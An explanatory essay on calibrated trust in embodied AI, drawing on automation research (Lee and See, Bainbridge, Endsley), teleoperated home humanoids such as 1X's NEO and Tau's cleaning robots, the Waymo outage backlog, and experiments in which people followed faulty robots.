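# Calibrated trust in embodied AI: showing people what a robot or assistive system can and cannot do

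## What it means to trust a machine the right amount

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what a system can do at a particular task in particular conditions. Researchers developed the idea while studying automation in cockpits, control rooms and factories, where pilots and operators must decide how much to rely on a machine that works well most of the time. People without a pilot's or operator's training now face the same decision with embodied AI, which is software that senses and acts through a physical body. Examples include household robots, robotic arms for disabled people and cars that steer themselves for part of a journey. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that robots are entering the places where people live and receive care faster than anyone can establish when those robots deserve trust.

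Every such machine has a competence boundary, the line between the conditions in which it performs a task reliably and those in which it does not. Beyond that line, a person has to take over, perhaps the owner, a carer, or a remote operator who watches through the robot's cameras. The transfer of a task from the machine to that person is a handback, as when a driver takes the wheel because the car can no longer steer itself. The person's trust therefore has to match the machine's competence, and whoever takes over has to be able to handle the task.

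### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and matters to them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review whose vocabulary researchers still use, treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when things could go wrong. Other researchers had defined trust as an intention or a behaviour, but Lee and See objected that behaviour has too many other causes. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

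Reliance is what a person does with a machine, such as following a robot, delegating a chore to it, or ceasing to watch it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, so someone may rate a machine as unreliable on a questionnaire and then do what it suggests. A study that uses only a questionnaire misses reliance, which is arguably the more important of the two.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the machine. Pagliarani and colleagues define it as the extent to which a robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance, by bystanders as well as users. A manufacturer can therefore raise trust without making the robot more trustworthy. Pagliarani and colleagues think this is already happening with home robots, whose makers lead with expressive faces, plush surfaces and selected demonstration videos that win people over before anyone has seen the robot do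 everyday work.

For the same reason, an experiment in which a feature makes people trust a robot more does not show that the feature is good. When Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed the field in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, they excluded studies that did not compare people's trust with the system's actual ability, which left 96 of more than 1,000 papers.

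Overtrust is trust above what the machine's competence warrants, and undertrust is trust below it. Researchers call the corresponding behaviours misuse and disuse, terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, in which people rely on automation where they should not and stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit they had hoped for. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people around it, leaving the human whatever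 tasks remain.

People who readily trust automation are not clearly the ones most at risk of trusting it too much. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that high-trust people may be better at adjusting their trust both up and down. One such result does not establish much, but it counts against the idea that general suspicion cures overtrust.

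### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways trust can fit or fail to fit a machine. One is calibration, the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, a well-calibrated person is on the diagonal, an overtrusting person is above it, and an undertrusting person is below it.

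Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when a machine's capability changes. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a robot equally whether its grasps succeed nine times in ten or six times in ten.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function, mode and moment rather than to the whole system. Lee and See distinguish between functional and temporal specificity. Functional specificity concerns the parts of the system. Someone's trust lacks it if they have watched a robot grasp objects reliably and assume it will also hand them over safely. Temporal specificity concerns changes over time, including changes of context that make the machine better or worse at the job from one moment to the next.

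An invented example shows why calibration alone is not enough. A household robot carries glasses from the sink to the cupboard. It delivers a dry glass safely 95% of the time and a wet one 60% of the time. Each safe delivery saves the owner 1 unit of effort, and each breakage adds 4 units. If the owner carries the glass instead, the saving is zero. If *p* is the robot's chance of success, the expected saving from delegating a glass is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8.

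For a dry glass, the result is a gain of 0.75 (0.95 − 0.20). For a wet glass, it is a loss of 1.0 (0.60 − 1.60). Suppose 80 of every 100 glasses are dry.

| Glasses delegated | Number | Success rate | Breakages | Value per glass | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80 | 95% | 4 | +0.75 | +60 |
| Wet | 20 | 60% | 8 | −1.00 | −20 |
| All | 100 | 88% | 12 | +0.40 | +40 |

If the robot displayed its average reliability, it would accurately show 88%, but this would encourage the wrong choice. Since 88% is above the 80% threshold, an owner who relies on the display hands over every glass and ends up with 40 units. An owner who hands over only the dry glasses ends up with 60 units and avoids two thirds of the breakages.

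The first owner's trust is calibrated to the robot as a whole but lacks specificity (temporal specificity, in Lee and See's scheme, because a wet glass is a change of context). Resolution can fail separately. An owner might notice that wet glasses are riskier and lower their estimate of the robot's reliability with them from 88% to 84%, when the true figure is 60%. At 84%, the owner still hands over the glass.

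How reliable a robot must be before a person should delegate a task to it depends on the stakes. If success has value *B* and failure does harm *C*, delegation is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). Suppose *B* is 1. If *C* is 4 for dropping a dry glass, the threshold is 80%, but if *C* is 99 for spilling a pan of boiling water near a child, it rises to 99%. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time is therefore reliable enough to carry the glass but not the pan. Even someone who judges a robot's competence accurately also needs to know how much harm a failure would do before deciding whether to rely on it.

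Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance, process and purpose. Performance is the machine's record. An owner who relies on it alone may not learn that wet glasses are a problem until the robot has broken some. Process is how the machine works. An owner who knows that the gripper holds a glass by friction can guess that water will be a problem before the robot drops one. Purpose is the use the designers intended, which a manual could convey by describing the robot as made for dry crockery. Trust that rests on several of these is sturdier than trust that rests on one. More information is not always better, though. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who could see more of a model's workings became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

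A warning light for wet glasses may well help, but its value depends on how often the glasses are wet. Suppose the sensor catches 90% of wet glasses and wrongly flags 10% of dry ones. In the household above, where 20 glasses in 100 are wet, it produces 18 correct warnings and 8 false ones, which is tolerable. In a household where only 2 in 100 are wet, it produces about 2 correct warnings and 10 false ones, and the owner learns to ignore the light or gives up on the robot. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace many of them to designers setting the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is.

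### What automation leaves to the person

Even if the owner gets all this right and the robot hands back every wet glass, somebody still has to carry it. Carrying a glass is easy, but in a chemical plant or an aircraft, the work handed back to people may be the hardest part of the job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation tends to leave people badly placed to do that work, mostly in process industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

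The argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and both are harder than they look.

To take over, the operator needs manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it oscillating around the target. An expert who has spent months watching a screen may have become more like a novice. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the plant's response, since a strange reading might come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they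 need more skill than average when they are out of practice.

The operator also needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is general knowledge of how the plant behaves, which operators can recall quickly only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for that practice. The second is knowledge of the plant's current state, which goes out of date sooner. Bainbridge observes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over at once has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

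Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm must therefore detect problems, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When the machine decides faster than a person can, and on more information, the operator also cannot check its decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, although the designer installed the machine because it was supposed to judge better than they do.

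Bainbridge's remedies include a period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where this is cheap and simple. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely practise on the real system.

Her paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and some parts of it apply to the home better than others. People do not forget how to carry a glass, but they may well lose harder skills, such as lifting a frail relative safely, if a machine does it every day. Her point about having a current picture of the situation seems to hold almost everywhere, since a person who was in another room when the robot stopped does not know what it was doing or why.

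Human-factors researchers call this picture situation awareness. The American researcher Mica Endsley's model divides it into three levels, from lowest to highest: perception, which is noticing the relevant facts; comprehension, which is understanding what they mean for one's goals; and projection, which is anticipating what will happen next. A person might see that the robot has stopped with a full pan in its gripper, understand that the grip is failing, and anticipate that the pan will tip towards the edge of the worktop. Someone who reaches only the lowest level sees a stationary robot and has no reason to hurry.

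People who supervise automation instead of doing the task can lose skill, as Bainbridge described, and awareness of the situation, as Endsley described. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Critics have complained that explanations based on situation awareness can be circular, because an investigator may infer from an operator's wrong action that the operator had lost awareness, and then use that loss to explain the action. The complaint is fair when the action is the only evidence, but not when someone has measured what the operator knew separately from what the operator did.

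### Three points of failure

When a machine reaches the limit of what it can do and harm follows, the fault can lie in any of three places, and each needs a quite different fix.

A machine may have no measure of its own limits. A robot arm's software might assign the same confidence to grasping a wet glass as a dry one, and the arm goes ahead. A better display wouldn't help, because the machine has no estimate of its uncertainty to show. The only remedy is to engineer one that rises when the machine's success rate falls.

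Or the machine may compute such an estimate but record it only in a log that engineers read, giving the user no sign of it. Bainbridge notes that an automatic controller may even "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for it, so that every reading looks normal until the fault is beyond control. A gripper that squeezes harder as a glass slips would hide the problem in much the same way. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously", whereas engineers usually prefer performance to decline gradually. A sign of the limit is useful only if it is legible, meaning that the person who depends on the system can read it without expert knowledge and in time to act.

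Finally, the machine may clearly show its limit to someone who cannot do anything about it, perhaps because they have too little time, have the wrong skills, cannot move, or have been looking elsewhere for the past hour. Even an honest, well-designed warning can then leave the danger unchanged while seeming to shift responsibility to the person warned. Bainbridge described this kind of problem, and the remedy is to change who receives the task, how much warning they get, or what the machine does if nobody responds.

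### Why a body raises the stakes

All of this applies to some degree to software that only produces text or numbers. But people often have time to check a wrong answer on a screen before anyone acts on it, while a robot's error is already a physical action.

Pagliarani and colleagues explain that even a soft-looking robot can harm a person on contact through its speed, its weight or the elastic energy stored in its body. A soft surface does not by itself guarantee a limit on the robot's force, even though it makes the robot seem gentle. The severity of the harm depends on which part of the body the robot hits and whether the person can recoil. The people most likely to need a robot's help are often less able to do so.

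For this reason Pagliarani and colleagues treat overtrust and undertrust as asymmetric errors. Overestimating a robot may lead to unexpected contact, whereas underestimating it leaves a useful capability unused. That seems right about the worst case on each side. But they also point out that undertrust can persist, because people who expect little of a robot seldom use it and so never discover what it can do. For somebody who cannot wash or eat without help, not using that capability can be a heavy loss.

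Many physical errors are also irreversible, which limits what people can safely learn by trial and error. The owner of the glass-carrying robot could learn about wet glasses by letting it break a few, but nobody should learn the limits of a lifting robot that way. Little of the research has taken place where such losses occur. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 papers and found laboratory and online studies but no field studies. Participants in such studies presumably have less to lose from a wrong decision than a person at home with a machine that can hurt them.

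The last difficulty is that a person may not have time to take over. A glass that slips at worktop height reaches the floor in under half a second, too fast for any handover to save it. Bainbridge argued that manual shutdown is usable in an industrial plant if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure develops within a few seconds, by the same argument, the response must be automatic, however expensive, and nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Stopping can also be unsafe, as it would be for an aircraft in flight or a robot that has lifted a person halfway out of bed.

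## Home humanoids that hand difficult chores to remote operators

Two companies in California have remote operators steer household robots through difficult chores. If the robots handed those chores back to their owners, the owners would be left with work they bought a robot to avoid. 1X sells a humanoid called NEO, which is meant to do simple chores alone and bring in an operator for harder ones. Tau Robotics sends humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco, with an operator at the controls throughout the visit.

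### NEO and Expert Mode

1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. The launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised that from the first day the robot would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. It also listed folding laundry among the chores NEO would do on command. It mentioned remote help for chores NEO had yet to learn, but didn't say that laundry was one of them. The product page, 1X's *NEO*, gives "Get the door" as its example of autonomy and laundry as its example of a job for a remote employee.

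Early press tests were less flattering than either page. The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, and according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, the robot did not complete any task on its own. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. In an early press test reported by the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also under human control, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Because a person was making the decisions, much of the slowness presumably came from the robot's body and the remote controls, so a better AI model would not necessarily fix it.

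Those tests are a year old, and few people outside 1X can say how much has changed. 1X (2026) announced in April that its California factory had begun full-scale production, with the first robots going to its own laboratory and to internal home testing. The company says it sold out its first year's capacity of more than 10,000 robots in five days, though buyers had paid only a refundable $200 deposit. Late in 2026, SMARTmania still described customer deliveries as upcoming, with some American buyers due to receive a robot before the end of the year and buyers in other countries from 2027. There is no record yet of how households use NEO, so what follows about its owners is inferred from 1X's design.

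1X calls its remote help Expert Mode. SMARTmania describes how a session works. The owner chooses a chore that NEO cannot do alone, such as getting the house ready for dinner guests, and books a time. At that time, the Expert, a 1X employee in the United States, can connect only after the owner lets them in by voice command or on a phone. The light rings where the robot's ears would be then change colour and stay that way while the Expert is connected. The colour is blue, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The Expert wears a headset, sees the room through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head and steers its movements. 1X promises to blur the people in the picture. The owner can mark places where the robot must not go and can end the session at any time.

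At first, 1X blocks all cooking. The limit is crude, since some cooking is no more dangerous than tidying a shelf, but owners can understand it without knowing anything about robots. They also don't have to judge whether NEO is reliable enough to carry a hot pan.

### Tau's cleaning visits

Tau began offering robot cleaning visits in late July 2026, by invitation, at $30 for an hour. Its terms, as quoted in The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage*, state bluntly, "A person is controlling it." KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026) reports that one trained operator controls the robot for the whole visit and watches live video from cameras on its head and both wrists. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, describes this as joint control by the operator and AI.

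It is hard to say where the AI's work ends and the remote operator's begins. In ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), Koch said that vacuuming was "working pretty well already". A few weeks later, in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, he said the robot "doesn't know where to vacuum. That's directed by mostly humans at the moment." Both statements can be true if the AI moves the vacuum cleaner while a person decides where to clean. But a customer who hears that the robot can vacuum will probably assume that it can also find the dirt.

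Published accounts of the robot's abilities also conflict. Koch told CBS News that it could not walk upstairs on its own, whereas *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Reuters report relayed by the Greek site Newsit, lists stairs among the surfaces it can handle. Perhaps it climbs them when an operator steers. Newsit also distinguishes wiping, vacuuming and mopping from chores that need an operator's help, including loading a dishwasher, making a bed and scrubbing a bath. One customer found the robot fairly good at spraying and wiping a surface and less effective on the bath, but an operator was in control on every visit, so his verdict applies to the robot and operator together.

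Koch told CBS News that "we are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are". Tau cannot disclose limits it has not found, so it relies on restrictions instead. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau's robots do not use ladders, work outdoors, deal with biohazards or handle medication or cash. Most of these are jobs where a mistake would be serious, whether or not the robot is bad at them. An adult must also stay at home throughout, and anyone present can stop the visit. These rules seem sensible for a service whose limits are unknown, but customers still don't learn what those limits are.

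### What an owner can learn from a finished chore

When an operator folds laundry through a robot, the result shows that the service can get laundry folded and that the robot's hands can do the job under human direction. It doesn't show that the robot could do it alone.

Suppose that a NEO owner sees 40 chores attempted in a month. The robot does 24 short ones alone, such as answering the door, and completes 21. An Expert operates it remotely for 16 loads of laundry and completes 15. The owner has seen 36 successes in 40 attempts and may well think that NEO works 90% of the time. Its success rate alone was close to that, at 87.5%, but it has never folded laundry alone, so the owner doesn't know how often it would succeed. If the owner expects 90% for laundry without an Expert, that trust lacks functional specificity, in Lee and See's terms.

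The light rings do not solve this problem. Their colour shows an owner who is acting now, which matters a good deal for privacy, but not whether the robot needed the help. The rings also indicate NEO's battery level and attention, so the owner has to remember what each signal means. And 1X advertises NEO to people who want to go out and come back to a cleaner home, who will not see the rings while they are away.

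The need to book an Expert is more informative, because it at least separates the chores NEO offers to do alone from those it does not. The division is coarse, though. A robot that can fetch an empty cup may still fail with a full one, and an owner cannot learn that from a list of chores. The list will also change, because 1X expects NEO to need less help with a chore after an Expert has guided it through. An owner who learned in March that NEO could not put away dishes alone may be wrong by June.

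During a Tau visit, a customer cannot tell which chores the robot did and which the operator did, because both contribute to the same movements. Tau could separate their work, since it logs every motion input the operator sends, according to The Gadgeteer. KTVU reports that the company also keeps records of what each visit covered, how long it took and what went wrong. Adding the share of each chore that the robot did without human input would be a modest extension of those records.

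For now, Tau customers have little use for that figure because nobody is asking them to rely on the robot alone. But Koch told CBS News that he expected to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. After that, a family that has had two years of good cleaning from a robot called Chelsea will probably still trust it, although much of the judgement behind those visits came from people who are no longer there. To keep that trust calibrated, Tau would have to present the robot without an operator as a new service and publish its record separately.

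### What the operator can see and hear

An operator is more likely than the owner to know what to do with a stuck robot, but less likely to know what has been happening in the house. The two companies handle this differently.

Tau's operator watches every movement from the start of the visit and has the customer's instructions about off-limits rooms and objects, so they can take over quickly. The wrist cameras also show what the grippers are doing, which a head camera can easily miss when an arm is in the way. But Tau has disabled the microphones for privacy, so although the operator can speak through the robot, they cannot hear a reply or a shout from the next room that a child is coming.

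That could matter because these robots can hurt people. Tau's robot weighs about 35 kilograms. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids can fall and hit anyone nearby as they thrash about trying to get up. He said he would not want one near a child. Koch replied that technicians watch to keep people and robots apart and can put a robot into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor. This protection depends on the operator noticing a person in time, and the operator may not be able to see someone approaching from behind the robot.

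NEO's Expert can hear as well as see, according to BGR. An Expert who joins at the start of a chore can follow every step, but joining halfway through would be much harder. If NEO has stopped in the kitchen with a dish in its hands and the owner asks an Expert to take over, the cameras show the dish, but not that it came out of the oven a minute ago or that the owner wanted it on the table, not in the cupboard. Knowing those facts is part of comprehension and projection, the second and third levels of situation awareness, while live video mainly helps with the first, perception. Blurring removes more information, since an operator who cannot make out a face may miss that somebody is in pain or has not noticed the robot.

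A replay of the last minute and a note of the owner's instruction would help the remote operator with much of this. The plant operators Bainbridge describes got similar context by coming in early for their shifts.

Requiring the owner's consent also delays help when NEO gets stuck. No Expert can connect to the robot until the owner admits them, which is the right default for a camera in somebody's home. But if NEO gets stuck on an unsupervised chore, nobody at 1X can take over until the owner notices and responds. An owner who is out could do this by phone, if they happen to look at it. A household can reasonably want both strong protection against unwanted visitors and quick help.

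### When many robots need help at once

Helping a single robot remotely is easier than supporting a large fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic.

A few days later, Waymo explained in a public statement that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. By the company's count, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut caused a spike in requests, a backlog formed, and the slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It promised to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

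A hypothetical fleet shows how quickly such a backlog can build up. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one help request an hour, and 12 operators can each answer two requests a minute. About 17 requests arrive every minute and the operators can handle 24, so cars seldom wait long. If a power cut makes each moving car send three requests an hour, 50 arrive every minute at first, 26 more than the operators can answer. After ten minutes, about 200 cars are stopped waiting for help, and a new request takes more than eight minutes to reach an operator. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue eventually levels off at about 520 cars, more than half the fleet. The other 480 then send 24 requests a minute, which the operators can answer.

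The calculation depends on the cars getting into difficulty together. If they had trouble independently, their requests would be spread over the day and a small team could serve a large fleet. In a power cut, many cars need help at once. A precaution that is sensible for one car can also be harmful when 1,000 cars take it at the same time, which is a complication for robots that decide for themselves when to ask for help.

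Tau avoids the queue by giving every robot its own operator, but this is expensive. Koch plans 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each takes an hour, Tau would need 25 operators working 40 hours a week with no pause between visits. The obvious way to save money is to have one operator watch several robots, but Tau would then need a plan for when several need help at once.

1X spreads demand by making owners book time with its Experts, but if 10,000 owners each booked an hour a week, the company would still need 250 Experts working full time. Booking also doesn't help when a robot stops unexpectedly, for example with the fridge door open. Robots across a city seem less likely to all face the same problem in homes than at junctions, but a faulty software update or the evening before a public holiday could cause this.

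The connection to the operator can also fail. SlashGear mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently because its operator had disconnected. Any robot that relies on remote help therefore needs a safe fallback for when no operator responds. The right fallback depends on what the robot is doing, since lying down is reasonable while holding a duster but less so while holding a tray of glasses.

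### Training data and a safety net

The companies have a serious argument for using remote operators, which is that the robots can learn from them. Tau wants its robot to clean without an operator, and says the only way it knows to get there is "to learn from real work in real homes". Rearranging the furniture in a laboratory cannot reproduce the variety of a thousand flats. In imitation learning, a neural network is trained on recordings that pair what the robot's cameras saw with how a person moved in response, and it learns to produce similar movements. An operator's corrections are especially useful because they come from situations where the robot was about to go wrong. Newsit reports that early in training Tau's robot missed patches of floor behind and under furniture, which a person can easily spot and correct.

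The operator also makes the robot useful before it has finished learning, and can stop it if it does something dangerous. Both companies tell customers about the arrangement. By contrast, when Tesla showed its Optimus robots at an event in October 2024, people were controlling part of the robots' work remotely, and SMARTmania notes that Elon Musk did not mention this on stage.

The argument about data is persuasive, but it means that customers receive the robot while the company is still finding out where it fails, and the failures happen in their homes. Tau also requires customers to accept video recording, while 1X says that owners can refuse to let it use their data for training. Remote operators can protect a household only while they are watching. Tau's operators watch every visit, but NEO works alone by default, and an Expert watches only during the chores 1X considers hard. This creates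 an out-of-the-loop problem during the chores 1X considers easy, when no Expert is present and the owner has the least reason to keep an eye on the robot.

### What a humanoid can already do alone

Not every capable home humanoid relies on a remote operator. In September 2026, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a system that lets a Unitree G1 humanoid tidy an unfamiliar kitchen without training data from that room. GPT Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI that can interpret images, directed the robot.

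Many humanoids have a language-and-vision model that interprets the request and a separate vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movement commands. Huh and colleagues leave out the second network. Their robot first explores the room, recording video and laser scans, which Astra uses to build a three-dimensional simulation of the room. The simulation serves as a memory of things the robot cannot currently see. Astra then chooses from a small library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. Each skill reports whether it worked, so Astra can try again or change the plan.

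In one demonstration, a person asked the robot to collect the coffee bags and throw away the cartons that had gone bad. In another, a person asked it to fetch the medicine they had forgotten, without saying where it was, and to throw out a bad carton. The robot used its stored images to work out which drawer held the medicine, walked over, opened the drawer, handed the person the medicine and then threw the carton away. BGR's rule of thumb, that anything longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO, would have ruled out both tasks.

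These are demonstrations by the people who built the system. Goldberg warned ABC News that viewers of a robot video cannot tell whether someone has sped it up, hidden an operator or arranged the room to make the robot succeed that time. Huh and colleagues do label their playback speeds, and the clip of the robot taking an object out of a drawer runs at up to 14 times real speed. Two completed tasks establish that a humanoid can do such work without an operator, but not how often it would succeed in other people's kitchens. More broadly, Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* finds that robots are not yet in commercial use for most household tasks, and that a robot that seems to have mastered a task in a demonstration may be unreliable in deployment.

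Progress has nevertheless surprised some experts. Scientific American reports that in September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set household challenges for humanoids, from opening a door with a round knob to hanging up a dress shirt. He expected them to take years, but a San Francisco company's robot was meeting some of them within months. An owner's idea of what a robot cannot do may therefore go out of date quickly.

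Medicine shows how much a robot's abilities can differ from what it is allowed to do. Tau does not let its robot touch medication even when a trained operator is controlling it, while HomeBody's robot found and fetched some on its own. Tau's rule is the better guide for households for now, because bringing the wrong pills to someone who cannot read the label could do lasting harm, whereas bringing the wrong bag of coffee only wastes a minute.

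## Experiments in which people followed faulty robots

Remote operators hide many of a home robot's failures from its owner, but in some experiments people watch a robot fail and then decide whether to do what it tells them. In the two best-known experiments, most people did as the robot asked even after seeing it malfunction, and it is hard to say why.

### First impressions of what a robot can do

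People judge a robot's abilities before they have seen it do much. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) studied what shapes these judgements by showing people online videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes nearby. Viewers rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the robot could do each of 14 physical jobs, including laundry, lawn work and child care. They also rated its social abilities, such as understanding what someone is talking about. The videos showed hardly any of these jobs, so the ratings mostly measure how far people generalise from a single errand.

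One experiment compared a robot that took 2.3 minutes to complete a task with one that took half as long, far faster than robots could work at the time. Viewers noticed the difference in speed, but their average ratings of physical capability, 3.66 and 4.00, did not differ significantly. Some said the faster robot was still too slow, and others said speed had no bearing on other tasks, which seems reasonable. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions, and its size is unclear. The paper reports 20 recruits and 14 people left after exclusions, but its statistical test implies 26.

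The second experiment was larger, with 186 people after exclusions. Each person saw two of eight videos in which the robot either delivered the meal or dropped it. In some videos it gave warnings ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards"), in some it chatted with the actor about a basketball final, and in others it did both or stayed silent. Success mattered most, with an average physical rating of 5.30 when the robot delivered the meal and 4.04 when it dropped it. Although speech does not help a robot carry anything, it also raised the physical rating, from 4.35 to 4.74, which is about 30% of the effect of success.

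The two kinds of speech had different effects when the robot failed:

| Robot's speech | Rating if it delivered the meal | Rating if it dropped the meal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 5.18 | 4.14 | 1.04 |
| Chat | 5.59 | 3.93 | 1.66 |

Viewers' comments suggest that chat had raised their expectations, so the dropped meal surprised them more. Some found it odd that a robot that talked so much like a person did not acknowledge its mistake. Others said the warnings "revealed its limitations", though several people found them tiresome. The interaction was not statistically significant, so the reversal in the table is a pattern in the averages and may not hold up in a larger study.

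*Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* (Malle, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) argues that people apply to robots the inferences that work for other people. This may explain why a robot that talks about basketball seems better at housework. A person who can tutor a child would also notice that the child was choking, but a robot might be able to tutor the child without being able to notice the choking. People also draw inferences from a robot's body. Arms and fingers lead them to expect that it can perceive and act, while facial features lead them to expect feelings and even a sense of right and wrong.

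Malle and colleagues doubt that a list of the robot's limits would correct this, because people do not read manuals and some of these inferences are automatic. A person may therefore know that a robot understands very little and still react to it as if it understood a lot. Their chapter reviews other people's evidence, and they acknowledge that the effect of explicit information needs to be tested in experiments.

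### A home companion with strange requests

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether seeing a robot fail changes what people do. The researchers invited 40 people to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Some met a home companion robot that worked correctly, while others met the same robot set to navigate badly and give faulty spoken responses.

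The robot then made unusual requests, including throwing away a pile of unopened letters, pouring orange juice into a plant pot and logging in to a password-protected laptop, according to the University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*. In the experiment's scenario, these acts would damage somebody's property or invade their privacy.

People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Lee and See illustrate the gap between trust and reliance with an operator who trusts a controller but has no time to switch it on. This experiment found the opposite gap, because people did what the robot asked even though they doubted it.

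The university announced that almost 90% of participants (89.4%) had followed the robot's instructions. Since 89.4% of 40 participants is not a whole number, the figure is presumably the share of all requests that people carried out. Compliance with the request to pour orange juice on the plant was lower, at 27 out of 40, according to Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*. The other 13 people did not comply, which fits poorly with the university's claim that the vast majority of people will "blindly follow" a robot.

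Salem and colleagues also found that people's willingness to comply depended on whether they could undo what the robot asked them to do. So participants considered the possible harm but apparently not the robot's record, and a sound decision to rely on a machine requires considering both.

The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks, partly because the sample was small. If the researchers split the 40 people evenly, the share who poured the juice would have had to differ by nearly 30 percentage points between the groups to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall in compliance. Bad navigation is also poor evidence about whether a request to throw away letters is legitimate, because a clumsy robot might still be passing on its owner's wishes. Someone who sees the robot navigate badly and still throws away the letters may be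 judging the two functions separately, as functional specificity requires.

### A guide robot in a fire alarm

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) made a robot fail at guiding people, the same skill that people later relied on. The robot led 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. A few minutes later, a fire alarm sounded and artificial smoke filled the hallway. The same robot then pointed towards an exit that the participants had not used, although they could have left the way they came in.

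All 26 participants followed the robot. Robinette said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that his team had thought some people would trust it, "but we didn't expect 100 percent of people would".

Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so the experiment cannot show whether the bad guidance reduced trust. A participant's trust might have fallen a long way and still been high enough that following seemed worthwhile. Only 13 people saw the robot guide badly, and although all of them followed it, that result is compatible with as many as one person in five refusing in a larger group.

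Robinette and colleagues then ran smaller trials with other kinds of failure. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Some of them may have waited beside the robot for help instead of entering the room, but waiting in a burning building would also be a mistake.

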